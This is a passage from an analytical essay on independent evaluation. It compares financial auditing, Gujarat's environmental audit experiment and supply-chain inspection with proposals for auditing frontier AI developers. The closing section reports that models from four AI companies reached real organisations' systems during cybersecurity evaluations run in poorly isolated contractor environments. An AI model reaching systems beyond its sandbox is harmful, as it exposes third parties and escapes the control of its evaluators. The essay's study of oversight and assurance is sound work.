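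Investors do appear to have used other information from Form AP later on. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) examines cases where a company had to restate its accounts, meaning correct errors in figures it had already published. The partner who had led that audit usually led others, and investors could identify them from Form AP, even though the form had carried no obvious news on the day it came out. Shares in the partner's other clients did 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the restatement. Nobody has yet shown the same for component auditors, though investors could use the form to trace them in the same way.

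Some uses of the form also don't show up in trading. Several investors told the PCAOB that they wanted the information to decide how to vote on a company's choice of auditor, and a shareholder can vote against an auditor without selling any shares.

### Whether foreign audit work is worse

The fall of 0.43% is small next to the cost of a failure. Chen and Conaway describe two American companies, Sara Lee and EZCORP, that had to restate their accounts after failures by component auditors in Brazil and Mexico. Their share prices fell 7% and 5% on the day they announced the restatements. If a typical failure costs 5% to 7% of a company's value, a fall of 0.43% would be justified by a rise of about 6 to 9 percentage points in the chance of a failure due to the lack of inspection. That would be a large increase for a single year, but a country may stay closed to inspectors for many years, and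 investors may also demand a discount simply because they are less sure of the accounts.

Some evidence supports investors' worries about a lack of inspection. Chen and Conaway cite research by Lamoreaux finding that foreign lead auditors subject to PCAOB inspection provided higher audit quality. Dee and colleagues also found lower audit quality at the companies in their sample, judging by accruals, the parts of reported profit for which cash has not yet changed hands, such as sales that customers haven't paid for. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its business, and treat large departures in either direction as a sign of error or manipulation. The method is crude because a company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons.

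Downey and Bedard, in *Does Information on Audit Participants Explain Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations?*, had better data on who did the work. The PCAOB gave them access to its records of multinational audits by global network firms from before Form AP. Audits with foreign participants were of lower quality on several measures. They also took more hours, so the lower quality was not simply due to less effort.

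This comparison has a serious selection problem. Companies use more foreign auditors when they have more foreign business, which brings more currencies, languages, tax systems and subsidiaries. Their accounts would probably contain more errors whoever audited them. The extra hours could mean that these audits are harder, or that firms in different countries waste time coordinating with each other. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how the same company's audit would have gone if the lead firm had sent its own staff abroad. It might have gone worse, for example if auditors sent from Chicago to São Paulo couldn't read Portuguese.

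The bias could also run in the opposite direction. The SEC notice describes accounting scholar William Kinney's argument that good audit partners will have bad records if firms give them the riskiest audits. A strong component auditor would likewise look worse than it is if the lead firm chose it for a troubled subsidiary.

Kroeger (2024), in the working paper *Launch of Public Accounting Offshoring and Financial Reporting Quality*, deals with part of this problem by following changes over time after American accounting firms launched service centres in India. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change among clients of a firm that launched a centre with the change among other companies over the same period. Kroeger also weighted the comparison companies so that they resembled the affected clients on average. A company's long-standing complexity therefore can't produce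 the result by itself.

Restatements increased after the launches. Most of the increase was in revisions, which are milder because the company corrects earlier figures without withdrawing the accounts. The quality of tax reporting fell slightly. Clients' fees rose, and the accounting firms gained clients and market share. Kroeger interprets the results as initial lapses in quality, which leaves open whether the centres improved with experience.

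Accounting firms still chose when to open their centres, and they may have changed other things at the same time, such as taking on clients faster than their local staff could handle. Kroeger's finding that client numbers rose makes this a real possibility. Restatements are also hard to interpret, because a company restates only when someone finds the error and the company admits it. Worse audits would increase restatements, but so would better detection and more honest reporting. Still, the simplest reading is that sending work to new offices led to more small mistakes.

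Kroeger's result concerns audit work done by service centres, which Form AP doesn't disclose. An investor can use the form to look up a Japanese firm that did 6% of an audit, and may find no reason to worry about that firm, but can't learn from the form that a service centre did 20%.

### The lead auditor's duty to supervise

The PCAOB's inspections give some idea of why audits by several firms go wrong. Chen and Conaway list three problems that inspectors kept finding. Lead firms relied on component auditors' work without reviewing it properly. Poor communication between firms left errors and open questions in the audit. Some component auditors also told the lead firm they had done work that they hadn't done properly. Distance makes each problem more likely, but a lead firm could prevent much of this by supervising more closely.

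In June 2022 the PCAOB adopted rules requiring lead firms to supervise the other auditors who take part in an audit. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Planning and Supervision of Audits* (2022) describes the main duties. Before the audit, the partner in charge must decide whether the lead firm is doing enough of the work to count as the lead. This addresses cases like that of the American firm that signed for a Chinese one. The lead firm must also find out how well the other auditors understand the independence rules, and get written confirmation that they comply with those rules and that their staff have the skills for their assigned tasks.

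During the audit, the lead firm must tell the other auditors what their work covers and which serious errors in the accounts it considers most likely. The firms must discuss the procedures they will use and any changes needed. Afterwards, the other auditors confirm in writing that they followed the lead firm's instructions, and they hand over certain records of their work. The lead firm is meant to supervise more closely where the risk is greater. If one of the other auditors passes some of its work to another firm, it may help the lead firm supervise that firm.

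When the lead firm divides responsibility for an audit with another firm and does not supervise that firm's work, it must obtain the other firm's written statement that it is independent and licensed. The lead firm must also disclose in its report how much of the accounts the other firm audited.

These duties address poor review and poor communication more directly than dishonesty, since a component auditor that misrepresents its work can also sign a false confirmation. The records it must provide are a better safeguard, if someone at the lead firm reads them carefully and knows enough about the local business to notice what is missing.

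The PCAOB scheduled the rules, subject to SEC approval, for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024. On that timetable, lead firms first applied them to the 2024 accounts and have since applied them to the 2025 accounts. Downey and Bedard's data and Kroeger's paper both predate the change, so neither can show whether closer supervision has improved audit work from abroad.

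## Environmental auditors in Gujarat, and who chooses and pays the evaluator

Closer supervision of component auditors does not remove a more basic conflict of interest. In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Researchers struggle to measure how this affects financial audits because they rarely know a company's true figures. Pollution is easier to check because a second team can measure the same chimney again.

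Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used such repeat measurements in a two-year field experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

### Auditors hired by the plants

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Before the reforms, the plant hired and paid the auditor, but the auditor was still a third party because the plant did not own or govern it.

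The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and some audits reportedly sold for 10,000 to 15,000, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken and analysed all the required samples. The regulator gave the reports little weight and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

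### Random assignment, pooled pay and surprise checks

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The plant could not dismiss the auditor or negotiate the fee. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

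Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles in chimney gas, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

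The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which would leave them at around 5% of readings. For suspended particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely high readings under the old system also contribute a lot to the average. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

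Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because an honest audit was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but it did one or the other over 70% of the time when they found a plant at more than ten times the limit.

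### Why third-party status was not enough

The auditors under both systems were certified third parties, and some firms worked under both at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. A given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new system than at one that had hired it. This compares each firm with itself, so more honest firms joining the new system can't explain the difference. When the researchers also accounted for the pollution that the colleges had measured, the difference within firms was in the same direction, but the sample was smaller and the result could have been due to chance.

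Some auditors probably found violations and hid them, but an auditor who never takes a sample has found no violations to hide. In terms of the earlier worked example, a plant that buys a cheap, lenient audit can lower both the chance of finding a problem and the chance of reporting it.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them and the sample was too small to test each alone. Duflo and colleagues make a plausible argument, which the experiment did not test, that the parts depend on each other. They reason that without surprise checks, auditors could take the higher fee and audit as before. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business, even with some checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

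There is limited evidence on the effects of individual parts of the new system. At plants under that system, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. But the number of audit firms working under the new system also rose from 18 to 27 that year, so a change in the mix of auditors may have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked their work. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so surprise checks may help on their own.

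A reform in Italy is more informative about the choice of auditor. In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' finances and began assigning auditors at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the towns' surpluses and debt repayments improved, especially where auditors had been most likely to side with the mayor. The gains from this independence were also larger when the auditors had more expertise.

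Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the new system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, but according to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed cost for their audits. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, says academic auditors recheck the work. A plant that must pay a set fee to an auditor it didn't choose has little power over that auditor, so this version may keep most of the benefit without a central pool of fees. Down To Earth reports in *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random selection. Policy Circle argues in *Environment Audit Rules 2025* that auditing in India will need pooled fees in addition to random selection.

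### Inspectors in global supply chains

Western brands often hire inspectors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. These inspections can fail badly. In 2012, inspectors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared inspections of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

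Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or 5.9 instead of 6.5 for an average inspection. They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before, even after the researchers accounted for violations generally falling with each inspection.

Each extra training course taken by a team's most trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations, so four courses made about as much difference as who paid. Teams with longer-serving inspectors also reported more violations, though each further year added less. Postgraduate degrees made no detectable difference. Courses on tasks such as spotting a falsified payroll seem to have been more useful than general education.

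The effect of who paid looks small next to the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, so a factory that paid still had little chance to choose a lenient inspector. The inspectors also worked for one company, which had a reputation with the brands to protect. But the two results aren't directly comparable. Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no second measurement of how many the inspectors had missed. They also didn't assign the payer at random, although the auditing company's managers told them that brands did not decide who paid based on a factory's record.

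Short and Toffel's review, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, similarly found that outside monitors tend to be more lenient towards firms they have worked with for a long time and firms they could sell other services to.

### A pooled fund for AI assessments

AI developers often choose their own outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants did. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that this can create a conflict of interest even when the evaluator is a third party. It suggests giving early access to a group of auditors the developer did not select.

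*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) identified significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Drawing partly on experience with the PCAOB, it also recommended an oversight board that could discipline auditors, make them rotate and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

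Koivula and Tlaie (2025) developed a more detailed version in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Leading developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. At the spending levels they cite, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

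| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant, at a price it negotiates | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | A random draw by software | The plant, at a fixed rate | Academic auditors |
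| Proposed AI Assessment Fund | The fund | The fund, with developers' contributions | A second reviewer |

The plan differs most clearly from Gujarat's system in its checks. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews the work, but a reviewer who reads a report may not notice that a test was badly run. Following Gujarat more closely would mean having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. This would be easier in one respect with AI than with pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. But Gujarat had legal limits and standard instruments, whereas two AI evaluators could disagree because they used different methods, even if both were careful and honest.

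### Scarce experts, secrets and control of the pool

A random draw works best when many evaluators could do the job. Gujarat's 42 audit firms had more capacity than the new system needed in the first year of the experiment. An AI developer may have few evaluators to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced systems own equity in the companies that build them. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers. Strict versions of these rules would shrink the pool further.

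Random assignment can reduce the share of dangers reported if the assigned evaluator has less expertise. Suppose an evaluator picked by the developer finds 90% of dangers and reports 60% of those, or 54% of all dangers. A randomly assigned evaluator reports 95% of the dangers it finds, but it finds only 50% because it doesn't know the system well, so it reports 47.5% of all dangers. It would need to find at least 57% to match the developer's choice.

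Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client takes effort. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period so that they don't come to depend on one company. A term of several years with an end date set in advance would go some way towards giving evaluators time to learn about a developer and keeping them independent of it, since the developer couldn't shorten the term as a punishment or extend it as a reward.

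Developers also have to trust evaluators with secrets, which may include unreleased models and details of their safeguards. A leak could help competitors or attackers. A developer that picks its own evaluator can choose one whose security it trusts. Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund admit only evaluators with strong security practices. They also suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis, though Tlaie and Farrell thought encrypted analysis was not yet practical. Letting developers reject an evaluator on security grounds would reassure them, but they could also use this veto to get rid of a strict one. Confidentiality agreements can also protect secrets, but *Outsider Oversight* lists them among the things that can compromise an auditor hired by a technology company.

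The remaining objection is that industry would have too much influence over the pool, because the developers' own association would help to set it up and the money would come mostly from the companies under evaluation. A pool stops any one developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its next contract. But developers share an interest in lenient evaluators, and together they could cut their contributions to a voluntary fund that kept appointing strict ones. Gujarat's plants couldn't do this, because the regulator imposed the new system and the researchers had raised the money elsewhere. Setting each contribution as a fixed share of spending would keep a developer from paying less after a bad report, but only if the developer couldn't leave the fund.

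## How an AI safety evaluation differs from a financial audit

Much of the evidence on how jurors, lenders and investors react to remote evaluators comes from financial audits, so it applies to AI safety evaluations only as far as they resemble those audits. At the moment they resemble them only loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out a detailed plan for making the two more alike, and acknowledges that the kind of auditing it proposes did not yet exist. Several of its 48 authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more business if developers adopted the plan.

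### What the auditors would examine

Under the plan, auditors would use the developer's unpublished information to check whether its claims about safety and security are true, and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If they only checked claims, a developer could pass by claiming almost nothing, for example that it thought about safety before a release.

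The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an AI system permanently deleting critical files; theft or sabotage of the technology; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

The main difference is that auditors would examine the whole company, while evaluators now mostly test one model or product. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how evaluators' results can be correct and still mislead. A developer may run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside a riskier internal version. It may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them when it works as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. A developer with a secure public product may protect its training servers badly, so that a thief can copy the model and run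 it without the public safeguards.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and how staff respond to incidents. They would check hardware because a large amount of unexplained computing could indicate a model they haven't seen.

A subcontractor is especially likely to overlook a system that should be tested because it usually sees only one part of the company. A biosecurity firm can do excellent work on the public chatbot without knowing that an internal version exists, so somebody else has to notice what the firm didn't test.

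### Four levels of assurance

The proposers sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. (These are separate from AL1 to AL3, the access levels that Charnock and colleagues suggested.)

AAL-1 provides limited assurance. A single team tests one system for a few weeks to a few months. It queries several versions of the model remotely, can switch off some filters, reads a limited set of documents and interviews key staff. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between the developer's policies and its documents. It mostly trusts the developer's statements, so it would miss hidden models, deliberate concealment and abilities that take skill to bring out. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of remote testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.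 The proposers count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, the auditors spend months examining one or more systems and the developer's wider practices. They get grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of past incidents and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one people are using. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them.

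AAL-3, high assurance, removes most of the need for that trust. The lead auditor stays for several years, has white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision. Auditors monitor the company continuously and track its computing use closely enough to notice a major undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer pays them, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. A developer could still fool them with very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment.

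AAL-4, very high assurance, is for when the auditors must assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make surprise visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea is partly based on arms control, and its proposers think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI between the US and China.

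In January 2026 the proposers considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to follow by mid-2026 if auditors standardised their methods and found ways to protect developers' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's team inside Anthropic has some of the access to staff that the higher levels call for, but it doesn't meet AAL-3 because it isn't allowed to see the models' architecture.

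Missing technology seems to be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million a year. Even those top levels would cost less than the $10 million to $50 million that each developer would pay into the fund Koivula and Tlaie propose.

A reader would learn more from an audit's AAL than from the evaluator's location. An evaluator can do most of an AAL-1 audit over the internet, and location starts to matter at AAL-4, where someone has to get to a data centre at short notice. But AAL-1 is a low standard. Financial auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which the proposers equate with AAL-2, and some standards in other fields wouldn't count AAL-1 as an audit.

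### Audits and AI evaluations point by point

The table below compares a financial audit of a public company with a typical AI safety evaluation. It draws partly on Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with professional AI evaluators. Fathom campaigns for independent AI assurance, and one of its staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| | Financial audit | AI safety evaluation |
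| --- | --- | --- |
| Object examined | A company's accounts for a set period | Usually one model or product, which may change during the test |
| Agreed criteria | Published accounting standards | Mostly worked out for each job |
| Access to records | Wide access to confidential records, with consequences if the company refuses | Whatever the developer allows, often only remote queries |
| Form of conclusion | A signed opinion in a standard form | No standard form, and sometimes only a mention in the developer's own report |
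| How soon the result expires | The audited period is over and does not change | Possibly within days or weeks |
| Licensing | Licensed accountants | No recognised licence |
| Legal liability | Established, and investors do sue | Almost entirely unsettled |
| Inspection of evaluators | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | No equivalent body |
| Ability to repeat the work | Another auditor can return to the same records | Requires the same model, settings and access, and results may still vary |

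An investor who reads that a firm in another country audited part of a company's accounts has a fair idea of what the firm examined, but a reader can't tell as much from a statement that a contractor "audited" an AI system. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that the term could mean a check of the company's governance or a test for unfair outcomes, which are completely different jobs. If the contractor did only one part of a larger evaluation, the reader needs to know which version of the system it tested and which parts it left out.

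Shared criteria help a lead auditor control distant work, because a component auditor in São Paulo can look up what counts as a correctly recorded sale. AI evaluators often have to invent their own criteria. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that in every job she helps the client define what "good" means. She might need a new test for whether an AI navigation assistant distracts drivers, for example. This can make the test more relevant, but it also gives the paying client a say in the pass mark. A result from an unfamiliar subcontractor therefore deserves little weight unless the report explains what the system had to do to pass and who decided that. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that evaluators register their questions and measures of success before they see any results, which would at least stop them moving the pass mark afterwards.

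Access also affects how much a reader can learn from what a report leaves out. Under auditing standards, a company that withholds evidence without a good reason risks an unfavourable conclusion, and the proposers want AI auditors to apply the same rule. At present, developers decide what most evaluators see. Remote evaluators have also had trouble with strict query limits, updates during a test and busy providers that substitute a weaker model without telling them. Export controls and other laws may further limit what foreign evaluators can see. A list of what the evaluator asked for and didn't get would help readers more than a general statement that it had "early access".

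Readers often don't see the evaluator's own conclusion. Some of the system cards that developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks mention outside evaluators without naming them. Google DeepMind frequently does this, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Readers of such a card know about as little about the evaluators as investors knew about component auditors before Form AP. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*'s proposal, the auditor's report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. The developer could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to confirm that it is fair.

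AI evaluation results can go out of date so quickly that the choice of evaluator hardly matters. In the earlier worked example, the chance of danger after a clean report was 4.9% for the contractor and 2.1% for the embedded evaluator. Suppose the developer updates the system ten times, and each update has a 2% chance of making a safe system dangerous. (This figure is also invented, and the example assumes that no update makes a dangerous system safe.) The risk rises to about 22% for the system the contractor cleared and 20% for the one the embedded evaluator cleared. After ten updates, the age of the report matters much more than who wrote it. The proposers would have each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and become invalid or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially.

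Licensing and inspection let people rely on audit firms they have never heard of. An investor may know nothing about a Mexican audit firm, but she can find out whether the PCAOB inspects it, and the share price reactions described earlier suggest that investors care about this. AI evaluators have no such credentials. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell who is able to do the work, and large companies tend to call one of a few well-known names. A capable evaluator in another country may then lose out to a familiar one for reasons unrelated to quality. The proposers want an accreditation scheme and a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an evaluator's credentials. That body could also have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first.

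Even with an exact copy of the model, repeating an AI evaluation can be hard. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and an agent can encounter more situations than anyone could test. Brown says that outside evaluators of agents often have to test small components and then judge whether the whole system is probably safe. Two evaluators who agree about every component could still disagree about the system. Repeat tests are still especially useful for judging a distant evaluator, because a second team can check its results without trusting it or travelling to meet it. But repeating a test won't reveal that it measures the wrong thing, because the second team would repeat the mistake.

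### Who answers for a subcontractor

An investor can rely on an audit without judging every firm that took part, because the lead firm usually answers for all of it. If a component auditor in Brazil misses a fraud, shareholders can sue the American firm that signed the report. That firm has a lot of money and reputation to lose, so it has reason to choose its component auditors carefully and check their work.

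The nearest equivalent in AI is the lead auditor described in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lead auditor would set the scope, coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that subcontracting will be common, because few organisations know enough about AI, computer security, biology and corporate governance to audit a developer alone. The lead auditor's contracts could extend obligations such as confidentiality to subcontractors. Firms could also form a consortium, for example between a large professional services firm and specialist AI evaluators. If a separate firm tests the developer's computer security, the lead auditor would still need to see the findings. Otherwise, each firm might assume that the other had covered a risk such as tampering with training data.

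The proposers admit that accountability can weaken when several organisations work together. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, raise the same concern about reviews by more than one firm. They describe three arrangements, in which the developer hires each firm separately, hires a consortium, or hires one main firm that subcontracts to the others. The last is probably the easiest for an outsider to judge because one firm is responsible for combining the work. When the developer hires each firm separately, it may be the only party that sees the whole review.

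A lead auditor can also be a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. This is especially concerning because the proposal would bar people with shares in the developer from leading an audit but let recent employees of the developer do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. The proposers suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, and cite evidence that a signature requirement improved financial audits.

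An evaluator's approval is worth more when the evaluator has something to lose by being wrong. According to Fathom, the question of who is liable if a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm (the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system) is almost entirely unresolved. Evaluators are also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, so neither could pay for a disaster even if a court ordered it to. The proposers fear that liability could drive evaluators away from the most dangerous systems. They favour legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, provided that either the developer or the auditor remains liable. But protection also gives evaluators less reason to be careful, so its effect depends heavily on how strictly the law defines good practice.

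Nothing in AI yet fully replaces the lead auditor's signature. An evaluator's concern for its reputation partly substitutes for it. Specialist insurance, which Brown would like to see, could fund compensation and give insurers a reason to examine evaluators' methods. Published methods let other experts look for mistakes. But a customer who relies on a subcontracted evaluation still has to assess the subcontractor or trust that the lead evaluator did so, even though the lead evaluator faces little legal pressure to get it right.

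### Whether auditing is a good model to copy

An auditor can confirm that a developer held every required meeting and still miss a dangerous model. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for relying on checklists that could miss deeper problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

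Under the proposal, AI safety auditors could choose their own methods, widen an investigation when something looks wrong, and attack a system as a real intruder would. This should help them find dangers, but it makes their reports harder to compare, and a developer could shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal relies on an oversight body to limit this, but that body doesn't exist yet.

Auditing's history is another reason for doubt. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. It sometimes audited work it had helped to design, and it had a strong financial reason to keep Enron happy. Enron's collapse led to the law that created the PCAOB, but later scandals, such as the one at the German payments company Wirecard, showed that the problem persisted. The proposers themselves say audits have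 a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud and the public expects more from auditors than they promise.

The answer in *Frontier AI Auditing* is to be open about what each level covers. An AAL-1 report would make clear that its authors had mostly believed what the company told them, and readers worried about deception would have to ask for AAL-3 or AAL-4. This is more honest than a plain "audited" label, but only for readers who know what the levels mean. It also doesn't solve the problem of who pays at the lower levels. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the developer, but doesn't recommend one.

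It may also be too early for standards. Fathom, which wants them, concedes that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure what matters, including AI's long-term effects on society. A rule based on a poor test could steer developers towards passing the test, and revising the rule might take years, while AI systems change within months. Requiring audits before there are enough good auditors could also encourage rushed work. The proposers estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI in January 2026.

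The proposers would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. They also note that other industries often waited for a disaster. The US, for example, made approval of new drugs mandatory only after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. This history is a good argument for trying out audits now, since auditors will learn little about what works by waiting, but a weaker one for licensing, because a licensing body has to decide what competent work looks like before it can judge who is competent.

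### Checking developers against their own rules

Homewood and colleagues argue for compliance reviews, which are narrower and avoid some of these difficulties. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, which sets out how the company intends to keep severe risks from its AI systems at an acceptable level. The review doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, 12 companies had published such frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to having compliance reviews. Several people, including Homewood and Brundage, co-wrote both this paper and the broader audit proposal, so the two are better read as complements than as rivals.

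The reviewer can turn each promise into specific checks. For example, a company might promise that its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, will stay accurate after release. The reviewer could check whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether staff review possible threats every quarter, and whether they meet after each release. A second reviewer, even in another country, would probably get the same answers if both could see the records and interview the staff.

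These checks require less knowledge of AI than a full safety evaluation, so more firms could do them. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for their experience with compliance work and confidential information, but poorly for their knowledge of frontier AI. They rate AI evaluators highly for that knowledge and poorly for compliance experience. For a more ambitious review, they suggest combining an accounting firm with an AI evaluator. A reader could then place some trust in each firm for the work it knows.

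There is some evidence from other fields that employees perform better when they expect an audit. But a company can fully comply with a framework that is weak or so vague that it is hard to break. In its 2025 framework, for instance, Anthropic said it "may" seek outside expert advice before certain decisions, so it would have complied whether or not it sought any. Compliance reviews could make frameworks vaguer, since a company that expects a review has a reason to avoid precise promises. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies state the conditions under which they will act, and that reviewers point out any commitment too vague to check.

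How much a review should influence outsiders also depends on what the company publishes. In the most minimal version Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces only that a review took place, so customers can't tell whether the company passed. In the next version, the company publishes the overall result and shares a summary privately with selected customers, officials or others. Everyone else learns whether the company passed, but not which of its promises the reviewer managed to check.

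## Irregular, the testing contractor behind incidents at four AI companies

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that at least one of its models had reached real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. All of these evaluations ran in environments belonging to Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that had set up the tests for the developers. The environments were not properly isolated from the internet, although Irregular and the developers all assumed they were.

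Irregular was a small company with important clients. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report of a CNBC story, puts its staff at about 35 and its 2025 valuation at $450 million. In a press release that year, Irregular said that OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 cited its evaluations, and that Anthropic had used its methods to vet Claude 4. Anyone who relied on those results was relying partly on Irregular, perhaps without knowing it.

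According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's own account of the failures, the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulated attacks on several models, including the one awaiting release and another for comparison. That leaves little time for anyone to read the records of individual runs.

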